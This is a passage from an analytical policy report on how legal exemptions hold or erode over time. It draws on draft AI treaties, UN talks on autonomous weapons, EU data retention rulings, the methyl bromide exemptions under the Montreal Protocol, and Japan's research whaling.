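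Other proposals would halt the most dangerous AI development, but they also contain exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would preserve access to existing AI applications, and the body running the agreement could approve exemptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medicine. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a moratorium that would exempt one developer, an international laboratory called MAGIC that the member states would run jointly.

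MAGIC would give a single actor a blanket exemption. This might be safer than having dozens of competing companies, but every member would depend on controls inside one building. The exemptions in the first draft are conditional, and much depends on how the treaty's officials would judge whether a field is safe, since a model trained to design medicines may also be good at designing poisons.

Better algorithms would not make the general purpose criterion obsolete, as they would a computing threshold, but the criterion would be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. Inspectors can often infer the purpose of a chemical from its quantity, but they could not infer an owner's intended use from a model's size, because a model trained for customer service can also write attack code. A purpose-based ban on AI would therefore need evidence of what people did with a model, and for the worst harms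 that evidence would come too late.

### Autonomous weapons in two tiers

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. Many want to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by a group of government experts, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. But the same paragraph leaves open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a government could accept the whole text and later argue that its own weapon is excluded.

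The upper tier would ban, "in all circumstances", the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with the laws of war. This adds little, because such weapons are already illegal. Despite its absolute wording, this tier also has a conditional exemption. A state could keep the minimum quantity necessary for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. In the lower tier, states would have to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the draft mostly uses "should" when describing how.

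In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine might fail to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also asked the experts to restore a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning is a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon.

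The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Turkey had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

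In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 members gave the experts two more years to work on an international instrument. They will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference president told AFP that some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He expected the coming talks to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they only regulate. The members have therefore postponed deciding what an absolute ban would cover.

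### When the definition does the exempting

A third draft of the invented evaluation rule could read: *No developer may use a frontier model internally before an outside evaluation.* This draft has no exclusion and no 90-day order, so nobody could approve the intelligence agency's request for an urgent search for network flaws before the evaluation.

The agency's lawyers would turn to the rule's wording, and might argue that a two-week trial is not "use" or that a retrained version of an evaluated model is not a new model. If the regulator accepted either reading, every developer could rely on it indefinitely, without a minister's signature. By contrast, a poorly justified exemption order would excuse one model for 90 days. An absolute rule makes exceptions harder to get, but an exception created by reinterpreting a definition is likely to be larger and less visible.

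Much then depends on who can decide what the rule's words mean. Members of the chemical weapons treaty could do so by a two-thirds vote, and they used one to close the gap for aerosolised drugs over ten objections. The same proposal would have failed in the autonomous weapons talks, which require consensus. An absolute AI ban would need a body that could interpret it by majority vote and preferably met more often than every few years.

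It would also need members who stay, and several European countries have already left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines.

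## Do courts keep the conditions strict? EU data retention, 2014 to 2026

Unlike a country that has joined a landmine treaty, an EU member state can't withdraw from one EU privacy rule without leaving the EU. Governments that dislike the EU's limits on storing phone and internet records have therefore stayed bound by them and tried to loosen them. They have argued about these limits before the same court since 2014, so the cases provide an unusually full record of whether judges keep a conditional exemption strict.

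The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires phone and internet companies to keep communications confidential, and to delete or anonymise the records of them once the business need has passed. Under the exemption in Article 15, a member state may order companies to keep records for purposes such as national security and fighting crime, but only as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

*Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, divides the records into three types: subscriber data, which identify the customer; traffic data, which show who contacted whom and when; and location data, which show where the device was. The records don't include what people say or write, but a year of traffic and location data can reveal where someone sleeps and which clinic they visit. The EU's judges therefore treat storing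 such data as a serious intrusion, even if no official ever looks at them.

### Two refusals

In 2006, the EU applied the exemption to everybody. The Data Retention Directive required member states to make companies keep traffic and location data on all their users for six months to two years, for use against serious crime. The issue in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) was whether the directive was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

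The Court of Justice annulled the directive. The judges accepted its aim but objected that it covered people with no connection to any crime. It also did not define serious crime, did not require a court or other independent body to approve police access, and gave no criteria for setting the retention period between six months and two years.

The national laws that had carried out the EU-wide duty outlasted it. Denmark's stayed in force for almost eight more years. According to Lund, in *The new Danish data retention law*, the government dropped only a requirement to log a sample of internet traffic, officially because the police had been unable to use the logs. Lund chairs IT-Pol, a Danish digital rights group that opposes general retention.

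In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court of Justice held that EU law still limited national retention laws after the Data Retention Directive was struck down. It ruled that the ePrivacy Directive prohibited the general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but allowed states to require targeted retention, limited to certain people, places or periods. The police could access the data only for serious crime and with prior approval from a court or independent body, and had to tell the person affected once this would no longer harm the investigation.

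After *Tele2*, a law copied from the annulled directive was very hard to defend. The Danish government conceded in March 2017 that its law did not comply. It then postponed the revision five times, first to wait for guidance from the European Commission and later for the next judgments.

A smaller case in 2018, *Ministerio Fiscal*, made the limits on police access depend on how much the data reveals. Spanish police wanted the names of people who had used SIM cards in a stolen phone. The judges allowed such requests for ordinary crime because a name and address reveal much less about someone's life than a record of their calls and movements.

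### National security joins the test

On 6 October 2020, the court decided two sets of cases about national security. *Privacy International* concerned British intelligence agencies that obtained phone and internet records in bulk, and *La Quadrature du Net I* combined French and Belgian challenges. Governments argued that EU law did not apply to national security.

The judges rejected that argument. A law that makes a private company store records or hand them over falls under the ePrivacy Directive, whatever the law's purpose. In *Privacy International*, they ruled out the general and indiscriminate transfer of traffic and location data to intelligence agencies.

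In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the EU Court of Justice allowed governments to order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data in response to a serious threat to national security, though it had twice refused to allow this for fighting crime. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the government can renew it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review the order effectively, and retention must not become systematic.

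In this judgment, the court rejected the blanket exemption that governments had claimed but allowed a conditional one that let them store data on the whole population. Both readings of the later record start from this decision.

The judgment also arranged aims and intrusions in a hierarchy, so that a more intrusive measure needs a more important aim. With the change made in 2024, it looks roughly like this:

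| What a state may order | For national security | For serious crime | For any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, while a genuine threat lasts | No | No |
| Automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, while a genuine threat lasts | No | No |
| Keeping traffic and location data for selected people or places | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freezing records a company already holds | Yes | Yes | No |
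| Keeping the IP addresses of everyone's internet connections | Yes | Yes | Since 2024, if strictly separated from other data |
| Keeping everyone's identity details | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Serious threats to public security count alongside serious crime. Officials may use the records only for the aim that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. Suppose a phone company holds a man's location data solely because of a national security order. Investigators can see the data if they have good grounds to suspect him of planning a terrorist attack, but not if they suspect him of murdering his neighbour.

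### Closing a way round

Two cases in 2022 tested how strictly the court would apply this hierarchy. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a man convicted of murder in Ireland challenged the law that had let police obtain his phone records. The Danish government intervened to argue that police should be able to use data retained for national security to fight serious crime.

In a decision of 5 April, the judges refused to let data stored for national security be used for ordinary police work. Otherwise a government could have declared a threat to national security, stored everyone's data and used them much as it had before 2014. The judges also held that a police officer cannot act as the independent reviewer of police requests for data, even with the help of a separate police unit. A year earlier, in an Estonian case, they had ruled out the public prosecutor's office for the same role.

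In *SpaceNet*, in September 2022, the judges considered whether a shorter period could make general retention lawful. A German law required companies to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The judges ruled against the law because even a few weeks of such data could reveal a great deal about someone's private life. The ruling changed little in practice, because German retention had been effectively defunct since 2010.

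### A technical route to a weaker condition

*La Quadrature du Net II* (2024) relaxed the limits on retaining IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. A French agency that pursues illegal film and music sharing wanted internet providers to identify the customers behind particular addresses. Illegal sharing is usually not a serious crime, and in 2020 the court had ruled that states could not order the general retention of IP addresses to fight less serious crime.

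The judges now allowed general retention for ordinary crime if the law guarantees a "genuinely watertight" separation between IP addresses and other data. A provider would keep the list that links addresses to customers apart from any record of what those customers do online. The agency could then look up one name without building a picture of the person's life. If it kept requesting data on the same person, a court or independent body would eventually have to approve the next request.

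Mildebrath and González Vidal say the court was either distinguishing its 2020 reasoning or overturning it. The court still weighs the seriousness of the intrusion against the importance of the aim. But it can now treat the intrusion as less serious if the storage system has safeguards, so a less important aim can justify it.

The next case, C-661/24, could extend this much further. It concerns a data retention law that Belgium passed in 2022, after its constitutional court had annulled two earlier ones following EU judgments. The 2022 law lets or requires companies to keep traffic and location data to deal with fraud, malicious use and security breaches. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in September 2026. An Advocate General's opinion advises the judges before they decide, but doesn't bind them.

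Szpunar thinks the Belgian law fails, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), a press release on his opinion. He says the law covers a very broad set of data without requiring real separation, and sometimes lets companies decide what to keep and for how long. He adds that a national court cannot keep an incompatible law in force temporarily. British judges twice did something similar with the immigration exemption.

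However, he also proposes applying the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. A state could then order general retention for any purpose the ePrivacy Directive lists, including fighting crime, if technical separation prevented anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. This would reverse the main result of *Tele2*, at least for states that could build such a system.

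It is doubtful that anyone could build such a system. An IP address on its own may reveal little, but a long series of locations from one phone shows where its owner spends the night, even if the locations are stored apart from the call records. A strict court could adopt Szpunar's principle and still find that almost no retention of location data meets it, while a lenient one could accept a certificate from the phone company as proof of compliance.

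Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object that Szpunar's opinion gives more weight to the difficulties of applying the case law than to people's rights. He points out that companies now have to keep several overlapping stores of data, one for each aim, which increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the overlap comes from the exceptions the court has allowed since 2020, so removing exceptions would be simpler. When they wrote, on 20 November 2026, the judges had not yet ruled.

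### Denmark tries to keep its old system

Denmark's new law, which took effect on 30 March 2022, shows how a government can adopt a court's conditions and still keep most of its earlier data retention. The minister of justice may order general retention for up to 12 months if there is reason to believe that the country faces a serious threat to national security. The first order ran for the full 12 months and covered the same telephone data as the old law.

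The ministry attached the intelligence services' public threat assessment and statistics on terrorism cases as evidence. Lund notes that the services' assessments had described the terrorist threat as serious every year since the mid-2000s. The evidence may well have been accurate, but a condition that a country has met for more than fifteen years does little to limit an order.

A court examines a Danish order only if somebody sues the ministry, and the judge sees only the unclassified evidence. The order may expire and a new one may replace it before the judge decides. The 90-day order in the first section would avoid this problem, because the reviewer has to consent first.

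The government also wanted police to use the stored data against serious crime. In its notes on the law, it warned of a "substantial litigation risk", a phrase that Lund says no earlier Danish law had used. The court's Irish ruling came six days after the law took effect. The condition it applied was clear enough that the national police and the director of public prosecutions told their staff the same day to stop requesting the data except in national security cases.

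The ministry then turned to targeted retention, the new law's fallback. The police would divide the country into squares of three kilometres by three. A square would qualify if its reported serious crimes over three years exceeded 1.5 times the national average per square. Squares with many convicted residents would qualify in the same way.

But the law counts crimes without adjusting for population, so any fairly large town will qualify. If the average square has 10 reported crimes, the threshold is 15. A suburb with 5,000 residents and 20 crimes would then qualify, while a village with 50 residents and 5 crimes would not, although its crime rate is 25 times as high.

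The police expected the squares, together with a long list of sensitive places such as stations, bridges and major roads, to cover 11% of Denmark's territory and 67% of its population, about 3.9 million people. The judges had suggested targeting places with a high incidence of serious crime, but the Danish formula mainly selects places with many people.

The law also widened the definition of serious crime, lowering the general threshold from offences with a maximum sentence of six years to those with a maximum of three. It required companies to refuse customers' requests to see data stored under a targeted order, and the map was to stay secret, so people could not easily find out that they were in a covered area.

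The Danish state had lost little by delaying. Prosecutors had used retained data in more than 10,000 criminal cases since 2007. In 2022, the ministry concluded that the illegality would generally not affect those cases, and it planned no automatic re-examination. A government that expects to keep the benefits of an unlawful exemption has less reason to pass a new law quickly.

### France and the other governments

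In October 2022, France's prime minister extended general data retention by decree for another year, a year and a half after the Council of State had let it continue. In a press release, *Data retention* (2022), Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, complained that the decree cited a current and serious threat without giving details or evidence. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that French prosecutors have attested to a persistent terrorist threat since 1994. By November 2026, Berthélémy and Lund were describing retention for national security in both France and Denmark as permanent in practice.

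The Council of State had also accepted that police could freeze records for a criminal investigation when companies already held them for national security. Its judges thought the alternative, targeted retention, was unworkable because nobody can know in advance who will commit a crime or where. The EU court's Irish ruling a year later is hard to reconcile with this use of national security records.

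Other governments share the French doubts about targeting. In the Council of the EU's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), a collection of governments' comments, Bulgaria argued that criminals could make calls from outside the covered areas or register phones in other people's names. The areas phone masts cover also don't match the boundaries on police maps. Czechia called targeting technically demanding, costly and not very effective.

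These are reasonable objections under a necessity test. But the governments also have to show that general retention works, and Lund says that Denmark had offered only anecdotes since 2007. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, say that companies often delete traffic data before investigators' requests arrive. A careful comparison of investigations in Germany, which has no general retention, with those in neighbouring countries would be better evidence than more anecdotes.

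In July 2025, the research firm Cullen International surveyed 18 European countries. Only Germany, the Netherlands and Romania had no retention rules in force. Nearly all the countries surveyed imposed general retention. EU law allows this for identity details, and for traffic and location data during a genuine national security threat, so these countries were not necessarily breaking it. Only Belgium, Denmark and the UK provided for targeted retention, the alternative that the judges proposed in 2016.

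Belgium set criteria to narrow its data retention, but Berthélémy and Lund say that the criteria cover almost the entire country. If so, Belgium and Denmark both met the demand for a narrower measure with a test that would cover most of their people.

Some governments would now prefer to exclude national security from EU retention rules. When asked about this in the 2025 questionnaire, Czechia was in favour, while Bulgaria pointed out that the court had placed such retention under the ePrivacy Directive. The change would turn a conditional exemption into a blanket one like the AI Act's. Mildebrath and González Vidal warn that national retention laws would still have to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights.

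### The arithmetic of a renewal clock

French and Danish data retention orders expire after a year at most, yet retention continues. These orders have a renewal clock, a time limit after which an exemption lapses unless somebody justifies it again. Simple arithmetic shows how much the outcome depends on the reviewer.

If a reviewer refuses each renewal with probability *p*, regardless of earlier decisions, the exemption survives *n* renewals with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

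| Chance of refusal at each renewal | Survives 5 renewals | Survives 10 | Survives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If an exemption comes up for renewal once a year, a reviewer who refuses one renewal in ten will end it after about a decade on average, and a reviewer who refuses one in a hundred will take about a century. With 90-day orders, the averages fall to about two and a half years and 25 years. Shorter renewal periods therefore help, as long as more frequent reviews don't make the reviewer less careful.

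*p* also depends on whether anyone reviews the renewal. If judges examine every order and refuse one in ten, *p* is 10%. If they are equally strict but only one order in ten reaches them before it expires, as could happen under a system like Denmark's, *p* is 1%, and the chance that an exemption survives five renewals rises from 59% to 95%.

The formula is also too optimistic because real renewals resemble one another. Suppose half of all exemptions go to a reviewer who never refuses and half to one who refuses one renewal in five. The average refusal rate starts at 10%, but 66% of the exemptions survive five renewals and 51% survive twenty. The strict reviewer soon ends most of the exemptions assigned to them, while the other reviewer's exemptions continue indefinitely.

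A long run of renewals doesn't prove that a reviewer is lax, since the threat may persist. That possibility is a reason to choose a condition that can stop being true. Under the 90-day order, a minister who argued only that rival states were developing dangerous AI could make the same argument every quarter for decades. Under the draft, the minister also has to explain why no smaller departure would work for the named model, and that explanation should change once an evaluator with the right security clearance becomes available.

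### An exemption that lapsed and came back

The EU's temporary rules on scanning private messages had a stricter time limit, because renewing them required a new law. From 2021, a derogation from the ePrivacy Directive let online services scan messages for child sexual abuse material and report what they found. Lawmakers extended it once, until 3 April 2026, while they negotiated permanent rules.

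This time the European Parliament refused to agree. It rejected the proposed regime in March, so the derogation lapsed, according to Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026). The ordinary confidentiality rule then returned without anyone having to win a court case or prove that scanning was disproportionate.

National governments moved to revive the derogation in June and succeeded in July. EUbusiness's *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU accepted the Parliament's amendments, citing the measure's specific purpose and limited duration. The interim rules now expire on 3 April 2028, when they will be almost seven years old.

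The lapse gave the Parliament bargaining power, but for more than three months it also left services without a clear legal basis for scanning. Supporters say reports from such services are often the only way to uncover abuse. Such a gap puts pressure on lawmakers to restore the exemption quickly. The formula above leaves out this pressure because it treats the first refusal as final. An AI exemption that supported an active cyber defence programme would probably create similar pressure as soon as it expired.

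### When legislators overrule the reviewer

In September 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees Europol, reprimanded the agency for storing large amounts of data without establishing which people it could lawfully hold data on, as its rules required. National police forces send Europol large sets of data, which can include information about people with no link to any crime. The Supervisor had opened its inquiry in 2019.

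On 3 January 2022, the supervisor ordered Europol to sort each new set of data within six months and erase whatever it had not sorted by then. For data it already held, Europol had 12 months to comply with the order (EDPS, 2022).

The deadline for the old data never had its intended effect. An amended Europol regulation came into force on 28 June 2022, and its transitional rules let the agency keep processing existing data under certain conditions. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing* reports that the supervisor sued in September to annul two of the new provisions, which it said seriously undermined legal certainty.

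The EU's General Court dismissed the case a year later without deciding whether the provisions were lawful. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), the supervisor, like any other person or company, had to show that the new law directly concerned it. The judges found that the supervisor's powers had not changed, and that an administrative decision such as its erasure order could not affect legislation.

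Riehle (2025), in *AG*, reports that an Advocate General took the supervisor's side on appeal, arguing that a narrow reading of the right to sue should not limit the supervisor's role in enforcing data protection. The Court of Justice disagreed on 17 November 2026. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, summarises the Court's view that the supervisor is not a constitutional body and so has a limited mandate.

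Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, published on a Swedish campaign site, overstates the judgment's effect by arguing that it makes the supervisor pointless. The supervisor can still give Europol orders under the current law. The judges decided only that this plaintiff could not challenge the amendment in this way and, as Alexandersson acknowledges, did not find it lawful. A person whose data Europol holds might have a better claim to be directly affected, but would first have to find out that Europol holds it.

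More than four years passed between the amendment and the final judgment, and no court examined whether the amendment respected people's rights. A strict reviewer had provoked a change in the law, an example of deliberate widening, the first route of erosion. Lawmakers could respond the same way to an AI regulator that refused an exemption for an important government project. Giving the regulator the right to challenge the new law in court would help, but the EU treaties list the institutions that have that right automatically, so adding a regulator to the list would require a treaty change.

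### Did the test hold?

The judgments are the main evidence that the court kept its conditions strict. In 2014, 2016 and twice in 2022, it refused to let states store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. It did so despite repeated requests from governments, and in cases about murder and terrorism, where the pressure to give way must have been strong. It also extended its test to national security, which governments had tried to exclude. Danish police changed their practice on the day of a ruling, and two Belgian laws were struck down.

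According to Berthélémy and Lund, the court began to give in to governments in 2020, when it accepted general retention for national security, and went further in 2024. They recall that Szpunar had urged a more "pragmatic" approach before the 2024 judgment, partly because member states refused to apply the existing one. Relaxing a condition for that reason would give governments an incentive not to comply.

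The two accounts mostly describe different things. Up to 2022, the court kept its central prohibition, while governments went on storing much the same data under national security orders or very broad targeting. Judges were good at rejecting arguments that reached them, but had much less control over how long a government took to comply or what it put in its next law. The 2024 judgment is more worrying for supporters of conditional exemptions because government resistance seems to have influenced the test itself, though only for IP addresses and in return for safeguards that could offer real protection.

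Conditional exemptions still compare fairly well with the likely alternative. If national security had stayed outside EU law, that law would not have required Danish and French orders to state a threat or set an expiry date, and police might have used the data for any crime. Even where the conditions did not end general retention, they made it harder to justify and restricted how the data could be used.

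If the court follows Szpunar in the pending Belgian case and accepts weak forms of separation, general retention for fighting crime will return twelve years after *Digital Rights Ireland*. If it requires that nobody be able to draw conclusions from the stored data, the condition may be too strict for any real system of location records to meet. Either way, Belgium would probably have to rewrite its third law.

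## Do exempt activities grow? A fumigant, whaling and national security

Critics of blanket exemptions expect the exempt activity to grow. Checking this requires many years of figures on the activity, which most exemptions don't produce. Two environmental treaties are unusual in requiring governments to report what they do under an exemption, one for a pesticide gas and the other for research whaling. The EU's national security exclusion has no such figures, but its wording has changed from one law to the next.

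### One gas, two exemptions

Methyl bromide kills insects, weeds and soil pests. Farmers used to inject it into the ground before planting, and exporters still fumigate logs, fruit and grain with it. It also destroys ozone. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, added controls on it in 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–16 July 2022* (2022). Richer countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015.

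The ban has two exemptions. The one for critical uses is conditional on a government showing that losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market and that no feasible alternative exists. The other is a blanket exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which keep pests from spreading between countries or meet official requirements for exports. *Methyl Bromide*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of fumigating nuts just before export because the destination country requires it. The treaty sets no limit on these treatments and no end date. Governments only have to report the amount each year, according to a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

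Both designs therefore apply at the same time to the same chemical and the same governments under the same treaty, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as is possible in treaty law.

A critical use goes through a yearly procedure, which the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024), the treaty's expert advisers, describes:

1. A government nominates an amount for a particular use in a particular year. It should not ask for more than before, except in unforeseen circumstances.
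2. A committee of fumigation specialists checks the nomination against the criteria. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information.
3. The treaty's members decide at their annual meeting.
4. The government reports how much it used or authorised and what stocks it has left.

The resulting permissions are narrow. For 2022, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIII/6* allowed Argentina 5.9 tonnes for tomatoes and 3.7 tonnes for strawberries. The totals fell quickly:

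| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The increase in 2015 came when the ban reached developing countries, which could then apply for critical-use exemptions too. By 2026, no government was requesting one.

Refusals explain only a small part of the decline. The members cut requests by 12% to 20% each year up to 2013, but every year until 2014, governments asked for less than they had received the year before. The procedure probably worked mostly by making governments and farmers expect that permission would run out.

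Quarantine and pre-shipment use did not grow either, but it has continued. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) reports about 8,000 tonnes in both 2023 and 2024, after a fall of roughly 20% over a few years, which implies about 10,000 tonnes beforehand. Critical uses alone were well above 10,000 tonnes in 2005. The blanket exemption now covers almost all the methyl bromide that governments report using.

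The amount of methyl bromide in the air fell for years, then levelled off after 2019. The panel thinks it is unlikely to fall further unless the remaining emissions do. The panel estimates that quarantine and pre-shipment treatments release 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that eliminating these emissions would speed up the recovery of the ozone layer.

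### Were there substitutes?

The two exemptions cover different uses, and the fumigant may be harder to replace in quarantine than on farms. A farmer can tolerate a few surviving insects, but a few survivors in a shipment can start an infestation in a new country. One demanding standard for quarantine treatments is a kill rate of 99.9968%. The importing country also has to accept the treatment. India required logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with methyl bromide before shipping, so a Uruguayan exporter could not switch to another treatment on its own. If governments put the uses that were hardest to replace into the blanket exemption from the start, we can learn little about the exemption's design from the fact that it survived.

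That explanation is only partly right, because some users had substitutes and switched once they had a reason to. For pre-shipment treatments, the panel says several alternatives work at least as well and are safer. New Zealand cut its exempt use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly because stricter exposure limits made the gas more expensive to use. Exporters there changed to another fumigant, stripped bark from logs or captured the gas for reuse, although some of the fumigation moved to India. In China, heat treatment reduced the methyl bromide used on wooden packaging from about 300 tonnes a year in 2012–2014 to 2 tonnes in 2023.

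Plant nurseries offer a closer comparison, because the same kind of use fell under different exemptions in different countries. The United States is the only country that counts fumigating nursery soil as quarantine. Everywhere else it was a controlled use, so growers had to get critical-use approval or stop. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes a year under the quarantine exemption, according to 2009 figures. Their use seems to have fallen since, but the treaty's experts have no accurate data on it. A strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada went through the yearly review instead, and its allowance fell from 14.8 tonnes in 2005 to 3.9 in 2024.

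The Canadian case is imperfect evidence that conditions work, though. The members approved exactly 5.261 tonnes for the nursery in nine of the ten years from 2011 to 2020. The amount was small, but this looks a lot like routine renewal.

The record of critical uses may also understate how much of the gas farms actually used. Only governments that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks, and in 2024 the panel thought unreported stocks might be around 1,000 tonnes. Surveys have since found people using the gas in sectors with no approval and no exemption. Researchers also cannot explain emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year from China. Some users may have left the approval system but kept using the gas.

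### Whaling under research permits

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government give its own nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit", and must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The IWC's Scientific Committee comments on proposals but can't block them. The exemption is conditional because the purpose must be research, but the government that wants the whales also issues the permit.

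Governments made little use of the research exemption while they could hunt commercially. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* reports that 840 whales were killed under Japanese permits in the 31 years before the IWC's moratorium on commercial whaling, or about 27 a year. Japan first objected to the moratorium, so it was not bound by it, but later withdrew the objection. Its Antarctic research programme began in the 1987/88 season, immediately after its last commercial season there.

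From then until 2018/19, Japan's permit catches in the IWC's *Total catches since 1986* add up to about 17,560 whales. That is around 550 a year, twenty times the earlier rate.

| Year | Antarctic (season starting that year) | North Pacific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 273 | 0 | 273 |
| 1995 | 440 | 100 | 540 |
| 2005 | 866 | 377 | 1,243 |
| 2012 | 103 | 321 | 424 |
| 2014 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
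| 2018 | 334 | 306 | 640 |

The programmes also expanded to more species. Until 2000 Japan caught almost only minke whales. It then added Bryde's, sperm and sei whales, followed by fin whales in 2005.

Research whaling elsewhere followed commercial opportunities too. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by anti-whaling groups, says Iceland killed an average of 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan. The IWC's list shows that Norway stopped research whaling in 1994, a year after it resumed commercial hunting under its own objection to the moratorium. Iceland held its last research hunt in 2007, a year after it resumed commercial whaling. Japan stopped when it left the convention. All three countries stopped using research permits once they had another legal way to hunt, which suggests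 that the permits were at least partly a substitute for commercial whaling.

But research whaling grew much less than commercial whaling fell. In the last year before its research programme, Japan caught 1,941 whales in the Antarctic and 828 near its own coast, together more than twice its highest research catch. The moratorium protected many whales despite the exemption. Most members of the convention never used Article VIII, so this case mainly shows what one determined government did with it.

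### The 2014 judgment

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its second Antarctic programme, JARPA II. Japan initially argued that whaling under a permit was entirely outside the convention. New Zealand, which joined the case, replied that Article VIII was not "a blanket exemption". The judges held that whether whaling is for research does not depend simply on the government's perception (International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic*).

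In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice set a two-part test for Japan's whaling programme. The programme had to involve scientific research, and when it killed whales, its design and implementation had to be reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. According to the official summary of the judgment, the judges didn't ask whether the science was important or whether the methods were the best available. They also accepted that Japan could sell the meat, as long as it didn't kill more whales than the research justified just to raise money.

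JARPA II passed the first part and failed the second. Its target was about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the previous programme's, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The court found that the two programmes had much the same objectives, and that little analysis supported the larger numbers. It found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could make more use of methods that don't kill whales. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

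Japan's catches made its case harder to defend. It killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and its minke catch fell as low as 103. Yet it kept the same targets and said it could still get meaningful results. If that was true, the research did not require the target of 850 minke whales a year.

The court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic the following season. But the ruling came more than 26 years after Japan's research whaling there began, and it applied to one programme rather than to Article VIII itself.

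In 2015 Japan started a smaller programme that allowed it to kill 333 minke whales a year. A panel of experts convened by the IWC had concluded that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan went ahead, and also changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea, so that another country could not easily bring a similar case. The new Antarctic limit was about a third of the old target, but the actual catch was higher than the 252 whales caught in the last season before the judgment. Including the North Pacific, Japan killed 640 whales under permits in 2018, up from 476 in 2013.

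In December 2018, Japan announced that it would leave the convention. It left on 30 June 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. An independent review had formally narrowed the exemption but had not ended the demand for whaling.

### A security exclusion that got wider

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the GDPR's blanket exclusion for national security narrowly in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima*, decided in June 2021. Latvia let anyone who knew a driver's national identification number look up the driver's penalty points, and companies could reuse the data. The judges held that the exclusion covers only state authorities, and only when they are safeguarding national security or doing something in the same category. An activity does not qualify just because it is typical of a state. Keeping roads safe does not protect the essential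 functions of the state, so the GDPR applied.

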